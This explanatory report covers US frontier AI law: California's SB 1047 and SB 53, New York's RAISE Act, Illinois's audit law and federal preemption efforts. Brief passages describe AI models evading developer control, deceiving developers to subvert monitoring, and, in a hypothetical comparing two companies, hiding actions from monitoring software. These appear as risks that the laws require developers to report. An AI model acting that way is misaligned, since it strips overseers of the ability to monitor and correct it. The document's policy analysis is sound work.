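# Federal and State Conflict over Frontier AI Regulation in the United States: One National Standard, Transparency and Safety Duties

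## What frontier AI regulation is, and who in the United States can make it

Frontier AI regulation is the set of legal duties that governments place on companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, the states have written most of it. California, New York and Illinois have adopted laws that require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to a state authority. Illinois also requires an outside audit. The White House wants Congress to replace such state rules with a single national rule that requires little of developers, and in the meantime it has told federal agencies to contest them. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute, so no national rule overrides the state laws.

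Frontier laws are a small part of state AI law. All 50 states introduced AI legislation in 2025 and 38 adopted some, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Most of those laws concern particular uses of AI, such as hiring decisions, insurance approvals in health care or chatbots that pass for people. Frontier laws apply to the company that trains the underlying model and address harms on the scale of mass casualties or about a billion dollars in damage.

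### Which models and which companies

The state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A cluster of machines capable of 10^20 operations a second would pass that threshold after about twelve days at full theoretical speed. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump has since rescinded.

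Legislators use the amount of computation used to train a model as a stand-in for its capability because this measure is practical. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) notes that developers can estimate it before training begins, that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, and that data centre operators may be able to confirm it. A company therefore knows early whether the law will apply, whereas it can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists and count its users only after release.

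Training compute is also an imperfect proxy because better algorithms get the same capability from less computation, and developers now spend much of their computing budget on running models for longer instead of training them. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that a compute threshold works best as an easy first filter and should not be used alone. The European Union sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and lets its AI Office designate models below that threshold as well.

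Outsiders also have trouble telling which models are above the compute threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models had used more than 10^26 operations in training as of May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Mythos is not among them, although its hacking ability had alarmed the White House a month earlier. It is probably missing because outsiders lack the data to estimate its training compute, which California's law does not require developers to publish.

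The second threshold is revenue. A company that trains frontier models counts as a large frontier developer, and carries the heaviest duties, if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The California legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks too. Bommasani and colleagues had been wary of thresholds based on company size, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that a small organisation can build an influential and potentially risky model.

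### A promise and an obligation

Most leading developers had safety policies before any state required one. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 20 companies signed safety commitments, and several publish documents that define levels of risk and the precautions required at each. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, noted that practice varied between companies and that no law required any of them to publish such a plan. A company that dropped or ignored its policy was accountable only to its board and customers.

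An external safety obligation is one that somebody outside the company can enforce or check. For example, a state attorney general can sue over a missing report, or an auditor can insist on seeing internal records. The company may still decide what the duty contains. In California, a large frontier developer must comply with its own safety framework, and the state can penalise it if it doesn't.

How much this adds depends on how well companies keep voluntary promises, and the record is mixed. CSIS cites one tracker of the Seoul commitments that gave Anthropic a B– and every other leading developer a C or worse. Such grades depend on the grader's criteria, but California's legislators reached a similar view, finding that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*,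 the press release that launched the California bill in its present form, also argues that once the voluntary commitments become law, a careful company no longer competes against rivals that skip them.

### Who may make the rule

A state can legislate on safety without permission from Congress because it holds the police power, a general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of its residents. Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists, but one of these, the power to regulate commerce among the states, easily covers a product sold nationwide. Both levels of government can therefore regulate an AI developer at the same time.

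Where their rules collide, the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution gives federal law the upper hand. The displacement of state law that follows is called preemption, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) sorts it into a few types:

- Express preemption: a federal statute or regulation states outright that it overrides state law.
- Field preemption: federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves no room for the states. Immigration is the example in LegiSource's *Federal Law as Law of the Land*.
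- Conflict preemption: a company cannot obey both laws at once, or the state law stands in the way of what Congress set out to achieve.

Courts start by presuming that Congress did not mean to override the states' historic police powers unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose", a phrase that the Congressional Research Service quotes in a later edition of its primer.

Congress can also choose how much authority to leave to the states. A federal floor sets a minimum, and states may add stricter requirements. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids discrimination in housing on grounds such as race and religion but lets states protect further groups. A guide from Duke University (2022) uses that act to illustrate an anti-preemption provision, a clause in which Congress specifies what a federal law does not override.

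A federal ceiling stops states from requiring more than federal law does. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 Honda argued under local law that the car should have had an airbag. Federal rules at the time let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, because the Department of Transportation wanted a mix of devices on the road. The Supreme Court held that a duty to fit airbags would have frustrated that plan, and the driver lost even though the federal statute contained a clause preserving claims under state law. A federal AI standard could likewise act as a ceiling without Congress calling it one.

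Preemption has to rest on an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised, as Ropes & Gray explain. A president's order is neither, so the December 2025 order against state AI laws works through lawsuits, agency proceedings and funding conditions. Even if federal law conflicts with a state law, companies have to obey the state law until a court strikes it down. The Constitution also limits the states where Congress has not legislated, chiefly through the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine against state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate trade.

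### SB 1047

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, was the first American bill aimed specifically at extreme risks from frontier models. It would have required far more than disclosure. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, as well as expensive modifications of such models. The legislature passed it at the end of August.

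The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol detailed enough for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed it. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model, or used it internally except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

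From 2026, an independent auditor would also have examined each developer's compliance every year. A senior officer of the developer would have signed an annual statement to the attorney general, and developers would have had to report safety incidents to the same office within 72 hours. An incident would have counted if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if it hurt no one. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model and be able to cut off their access. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations updating the compute threshold.

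If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that barely met the cost threshold, the maximum penalties were about $10 million and $30 million. Damages could be added to these penalties.

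Phillips-Robins and Singer list several reasons the bill was so contentious. Developers feared the new liability. Advocates of open-source AI questioned how a shutdown duty would affect models that anyone can download, and the checks on cloud customers raised surveillance concerns. Critics also called the compute threshold rigid. This was only partly true of the final text, which let a state agency revise the number of operations each year but kept computation and cost as the criteria. The fight drew in the whole industry because, as Brice (2024) reported in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, the bill would have set a de facto national standard when no federal one existed.

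Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. A law confined to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", he wrote, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also argued that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading.

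Governor Gavin Newsom left room for state regulation when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. The bill's sponsors were unpersuaded. In a statement that Senator Scott Wiener released after the veto, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the decision an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble", arguing that catastrophic threats might emerge quickly.

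A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also singles out models trained with more than 10^26 operations, despite his earlier objection to regulating by size. The duties changed much more than the scope. SB 53 left out the earlier bill's ban on risky releases, its shutdown requirement, its cloud checks and its compulsory audit.

### "Trust but verify"

When Newsom vetoed the first bill, he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to advise the state. Their working group circulated a draft report in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. On 17 June it published the final California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which did not endorse any particular bill.

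The report starts from a problem that Newsom's veto left unresolved. Governments may have to act before they have good evidence of how dangerous frontier models are. They may impose useless precautions if they regulate early, or be unprepared for a sudden jump in capability if they wait. Bommasani and colleagues proposed rules that produce evidence, such as a duty to disclose test results. A legislator can support such a duty without first deciding whether catastrophe is likely, and the results then inform later decisions. They argued that the cost should also be modest, since companies already generate much of this information for their own use.

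The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major AI developers on how much they made public. On average, they scored 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for the measures taken against those risks, and 15 percent for the effects of models once in use.

The report called its remedy "trust but verify." It reasoned that developers know their own systems best, so the state should have them publish their safety practices and tests. To let others check those claims, it recommended independent evaluation, with legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith and for employees who report dangers. It also proposed a system for reporting harmful incidents, compulsory for developers and open to users. As historical evidence that such checks are needed, the report cited the tobacco and oil industries, whose internal research on the harms of their products was slow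 to reach the public. Some who commented on the draft found the comparison unfair, arguing that AI companies volunteer far more information than tobacco companies did, and the report disclaimed any suggestion that the motives were alike.

California's legislature followed the advice on disclosure more closely than the advice on verification. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) presents the bill as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations and calls its approach "very light-touch". It also says that legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the nation's first frontier AI safety legislation.

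### Uniformity and transparency

The federal government argues for uniform rules. In November 2025 President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). In an order a month later, he objected that a patchwork of 50 regimes makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some states regulate beyond their own borders. The concern has substance, because a model goes on sale everywhere at once and its developer cannot sensibly run a different safety programme for each state. Even similar laws differ in detail. CSIS found that New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California ordinarily allows 15 days. The argument about start-ups is weaker against the frontier laws, because their main duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

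The states argue for transparency because only the developer sees its own test results and near misses, and it has a commercial interest in making them look good. Bommasani and colleagues observed that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify a technology's harms, which they can hardly do without information. A published framework also gives regulators and employees specific commitments to hold the company to.

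A single federal statute with real disclosure duties could in principle provide both uniformity and transparency, because uniformity depends on how many sets of rules a company must follow, and transparency on what those rules require it to disclose. State laws already contain some of the provisions such a statute would need. CSIS found the same core in nearly every scheme it compared (a safety framework, its publication, and the assessment and mitigation of risks) and suggested that Congress build on it. California's law also allows the state to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent.

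The conflict is sharpest over whether Congress enacts federal duties before it removes the state ones, and how strong the federal duties are. If Congress removes the state duties before enacting any of its own, companies get uniform rules but the public loses information about the risks. Much the same happens, more slowly, if Congress enacts a weak standard that states cannot exceed.

### Chronology

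- **29 September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **17 June 2025:** The working group publishes the California Report on Frontier AI Policy.
- **1 July 2025:** The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026.
- **December 2025:** President Trump signs the order against state AI laws, and Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.
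- **9 January 2026:** The Department of Justice sets up a task force to sue over state AI laws.
- **20 March 2026:** The White House publishes a legislative framework asking Congress to "preempt state AI laws" that it finds too burdensome, as Stateside's *Federal AI Preemption vs. State Reality* reports.
- **June 2026:** A new executive order invites developers to give the government early access to their models. On 12 June an export-control directive bars non-US citizens from two Anthropic models.
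- **By late June 2026:** Illinois has approved SB 315, with compulsory audits. In Congress, the Great American AI Act would block state rules on model development for three years, according to the Washington Legal Foundation.
- **December 2026:** Congress has still enacted no comprehensive AI statute. California's first yearly summary of incident reports is due from 1 January 2027.

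## What California's law requires of a frontier developer

SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. They publish some of this information on their websites, where anyone can check a company's promises against its conduct. They send some in confidence to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters and can alert other parts of government to an incident. Employees can also take concerns to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for a penalty.

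### Who has to comply

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so some duties begin before the model is finished. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the model must also be a foundation model, which means it was trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks. A system that only predicts the weather would probably fall outside the law, however much computation was used to train it.

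A frontier developer counts as large if its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it, so a small laboratory inside a big corporation counts as large. A start-up whose revenue passes $500 million in one year takes on the heavier duties the following January.

Only the legislature can change these definitions. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them. It must consider whether a company could tell before training if the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders could verify the answer.

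### What counts as catastrophic

Most of the duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
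- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law excludes risk from information that people can already find in much the same form outside a foundation model, and risk from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

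The wording on cyberattacks leaves a gap. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the gang is providing human oversight, so the attack would not seem to meet the definition, however much damage it does. A July 2025 draft, printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), had covered models able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups objected that ordinary software can already assist in one.

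### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what precautions it takes if they could, and how it reviews that assessment and those precautions before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover the company's use of outside assessors and its plans for critical safety incidents.

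Several of the ten required topics concern the company's organisation. The company must describe how it protects unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model. It must also describe its internal governance, its use of national and international standards, its procedure for updating the framework, and how it manages risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

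The company decides what to promise under each heading. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the bill sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Two companies could set very different thresholds for the same danger and both comply. A company could apparently also comply by stating that it uses no outside assessors.

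The state can penalise a company that breaks its framework, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to keep the framework vague and promise little. Publication gives companies a reason to be more specific, because customers and critics can compare their frameworks.

Companies can also change their frameworks, which they must review at least once a year. They must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The act does not prohibit a company from lowering its own standards, and the public might not learn of the change until weeks after the company starts following the weaker version.

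### The report at release

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For a company below the revenue threshold, the report is little more than a product description. It lists the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses, and gives the company's website and a way to contact the company.

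A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its framework. Companies can put all this in a system card, the technical document many of them already publish with a new model.

The summaries may not show how demanding the tests were. The July draft would have required a company to disclose how much access outside evaluators had before release and what limits it had placed on them, and to explain why it decided to release the model and where its assessments fell short. The signed law requires the company to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but not how long they had access to the model.

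### Risks from models used inside the company

A company must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. It does not need to publish one for a model that only its own staff use, or that it shares mainly for development or evaluation. Yet the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that the most serious risks may emerge well before release. A sufficiently capable model might, for example, learn to get around the controls on it while the company is still using it for research.

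Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The July draft would have required developers to publish these assessments.

The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must restrict access to staff who need to know their contents. The act requires the office to review incident reports but not these summaries. It also lets the office pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but that clause does not mention the summaries. The act sets out no procedure for an official to follow if a summary describes an alarming result.

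In a letter that the committee reprinted, three trade groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) called quarterly reporting unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the summaries from the state. Confidentiality addresses part of their concern, but it also keeps outside experts from checking the companies' conclusions.

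### Critical safety incidents

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The act defines four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
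- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to the Office of Emergency Services can follow. It has to include only the incident's date, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company may amend the report as it learns more.

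Deception by a model is the only incident on the list that a developer must report before anyone is hurt, so the list provides poor early warning of theft. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report it under this law unless the theft led to death or injury. The July draft would have required developers to report unauthorised access even if it hurt no one, and the committee's amendments would also have required a report the first time a model reached one of the danger thresholds in its developer's framework.

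Members of the public can also report incidents, though the office need not review their reports. It must review every developer's report and may forward it to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. The reports are exempt from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the office must send the governor and legislature an annual anonymized summary, which could disclose that models deceived their developers but not which companies were involved.

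### False statements and redactions

A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its safety framework. These rules seem to cover interviews and sales presentations, since they are not limited to documents the act requires. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

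Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 gives no official an express right to see that version, so the attorney general would probably need to open an investigation or file a lawsuit to get it. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies.

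### Employees who report dangers

A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract or policy to prevent such a report. The same protection applies to reports that the company has broken the act's transparency rules. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what they report, and can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list of recipients does not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services.

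Support for such rules grew after May 2024, when OpenAI faced criticism for pressing departing staff to sign agreements that would have barred them from criticising the company (Tran, 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*). Newsom's working group had also pointed out that a company might ignore its own safety policy without breaking any law. Existing California law protects employees who report violations of the law, so it would not have protected an employee who reported this.

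The new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered a dangerous capability would have to rely on the older law. That law would protect a report that the company had violated SB 53, including its duty to follow its framework, but not necessarily a warning about a danger that involved no violation. The September amendments also removed contractors, which left outside testers and auditors without the new protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility in this way.

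Employees who do qualify have strong remedies. They can sue the company themselves, which no other part of SB 53 allows private individuals to do. If they show that their report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. They can also ask a court for temporary relief that an appeal does not suspend, and recover attorney's fees if they win.

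Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who reports a concern receives monthly updates on the investigation. The company's officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for reports that accuse them personally.

### Penalties, and two companies compared

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, depending on the violation's severity. The penalty applies if the company fails to produce a required document or incident report, makes a prohibited false statement, or fails to follow its framework. The act does not define how to count violations, so a court might have to decide whether a report filed a month late is one violation or several.

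These penalties do not apply to smaller frontier developers. For example, suppose two hypothetical companies, Fernhill and Stonebrook, have each trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. Fernhill had revenue of $300 million last year and Stonebrook had $2 billion.

| Duty or penalty | Who receives the information or enforces the rule | Fernhill | Stonebrook |
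|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Public | No | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about a model at release | Public | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Public | No | Yes |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Yes | Yes |
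| Warn of imminent danger within 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Attorney general | Yes, without a penalty in the act | Yes |
| Make no false statements about following its framework | Attorney general | No | Yes |
| Leave covered employees free to report dangers | Employees, through the courts | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous reporting channel | Company officers and directors | No | Yes |
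| Pay up to $1 million per violation of the transparency rules | Attorney general | No | Yes |

Suppose both companies discover that their models have been hiding actions from the monitoring software in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Each has 15 days to report it. If neither does, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from Stonebrook, but SB 53 provides no penalty for Fernhill's failure to report. A member of Fernhill's safety staff could still alert the attorney general and sue if the company retaliated.

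The two models used the same amount of computation, so they may be equally dangerous. The law treats the companies differently because of what they can afford. The maximum penalty is only 0.05 percent of Stonebrook's annual revenue, so one fine would probably matter less to it than the publicity of a lawsuit. If Stonebrook bought control of Fernhill, their combined revenue would make Fernhill a large developer too.

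### What the law leaves out

SB 53 sets no minimum safety level for models and requires no licence or government approval before release. A large developer could publish an assessment that found a serious catastrophic risk and release the model the same day, as long as its own framework allowed this. Because the developer may publish its transparency report at the moment of release, outsiders might have no chance to object beforehand.

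The act also gives the state no power to stop a release or order a model shut down. The attorney general can seek a penalty after a violation, while SB 1047 would also have allowed lawsuits seeking court orders. The act doesn't require an outside audit either. This especially weakens the duty to follow the framework, because often only insiders can see when a company departs from its own procedures. To learn of a violation, the attorney general would usually depend on an employee coming forward or the company contradicting itself in public.

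Like the working group, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, see the law as a way to produce evidence for later rules. They also credit the approach with empowering government to verify companies' claims, but the act itself provides few tools for doing so. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents.

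California has since moved towards some of the powers that SB 53 left out. In September 2026 Newsom ordered agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced two months later that his administration was recommending state-set baseline standards, compulsory independent testing and authority to order emergency shutdowns. These are proposals, and SB 53's duties remain in force.

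### What legislators traded away

SB 53 began as a bill to create a public computing cluster, called CalCompute, and protect whistleblowers. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in that form. On 9 July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener announced the transparency duties, and a week later an Assembly committee got him to agree to a stronger version. Opponents then won several concessions, which appeared in the text of 5 September. The Senate approved the amended bill 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

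| Subject | July draft, with the committee's amendments | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable in itself | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Summarised in confidence for the state |
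| Contractors working on catastrophic risk | Covered by the whistleblower rules | Not covered |
| Changes to which developers the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |

The audit requirement was probably the largest loss. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared a system without audits to letting students grade their own exams. The auditor would have checked whether a company had substantially followed its framework and identified passages too unclear to check, which would have discouraged vague promises. A summary would have gone to the attorney general within 30 days. Critics replied that there were too few qualified AI auditors and no agreed standards in the field. The committee had chosen to start the audits in 2030 to give the field time to grow.

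The signed law lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but it is stricter than the July draft in other ways. The July draft reserved the $10 million maximum for a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A company that unknowingly published a document late would have faced at most $10,000, and nothing if it corrected a first violation within 30 days of notice. The signed law has no such grace period and allows up to $1 million for any listed violation, although the amount must reflect the violation's severity. It also imposes basic duties on frontier developers with less than $100 million in revenue, whom the July draft did not cover.

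Many in the industry still thought the law demanded too much. OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against it, and Tran reports that opponents warned of duplicative reporting and harm to innovation. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also repeated the working group's warning that thresholds based on company size can miss risky models. Legislators adopted the September amendments to meet opponents' concerns, but the amendments made this problem worse by raising the revenue threshold.

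Anthropic was the only major developer to support the bill openly. In its letter to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company said it would prefer federal rules but did not think AI development would pause until Washington acted. It welcomed disclosure duties in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and, like Wiener, argued that a law would keep competition from weakening voluntary safety practices. Anthropic also acknowledged that it already followed many of the practices the bill required, so compliance would probably cost it less than it would cost a rival that had disclosed little.

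Safety groups largely accepted the compromise. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, had argued in July that the duties were minimal compared with what companies already did voluntarily. According to Tran, safety advocates regarded the signed law as a victory, and even some prominent opponents of SB 1047 praised it as more balanced. But Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had weakened the law and that legislators had traded away provisions on safety and liability.

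## How New York and Illinois extended the California model

New York and Illinois copied most of California's law, including its definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. Both shortened the time a developer has to report an incident and raised the maximum penalty for repeat violations. New York also created an office that can write further rules. Illinois added the yearly outside audit that California's legislators had removed from SB 53.

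### The RAISE Act before and after its amendment

Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

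The December version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Deployment included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance. The attorney general could ask a court to enforce the ban, and could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

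The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), drops the ban and the court orders and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Summaries of the law before its amendment, such as JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, still give the higher figures.

The amendment also narrowed the range of incidents that developers must report before anyone is hurt. The December version would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, unauthorised use of the model, or autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. The event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but it did not have to injure anyone. The amended law instead uses California's four kinds of incident, so a developer need not report a theft of weights unless it leads to death or injury.

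New York's amended law also dropped two ways to check developers' claims. Large developers would have had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to show state officials their safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law requires.

The change in who must comply is more mixed. The December version applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, regardless of revenue. Fernhill, the hypothetical company with $300 million in revenue, would have had to meet every duty in the act if it had spent that much. It now has only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer. The December version also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one, if the training cost more than $5 million. The amended law covers such a model only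 if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

But the amendment extended the law to smaller frontier developers, which must now publish basic transparency reports and report incidents. It also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and required large developers to submit summaries of risks from internal use to the state. Companies that only build products on someone else's model remain outside the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

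### New York's new office

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to New York within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. New York has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger as California.

The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that supervises banks and insurers. The office also receives the summaries of risk from internal use and may share both with other government bodies. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California it only has to give notice.

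The office may also write regulations to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include information about the aftermath of an incident and the delivery of safety frameworks to the office. A New York developer's disclosure duties could therefore grow without a vote in the legislature. This power seems limited to information and would probably not support a ban on releasing a dangerous model.

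Large frontier developers must also register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and contacts and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. Companies must renew it every two years, and the office can charge $1,000 for each day that a filing is missing or false. The act gives the office no power to refuse a complete filing on the ground that a model is unsafe.

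New York has had little time to prepare. Its AI oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and companies have until 1 January to file. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI rules (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

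New York's law does not require outside audits and has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). A state office will read what companies submit, but the state will have no new way to find out what they omitted.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois addressed that problem by requiring an audit. It became the first state to do so when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, with Republican sponsors in both chambers, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

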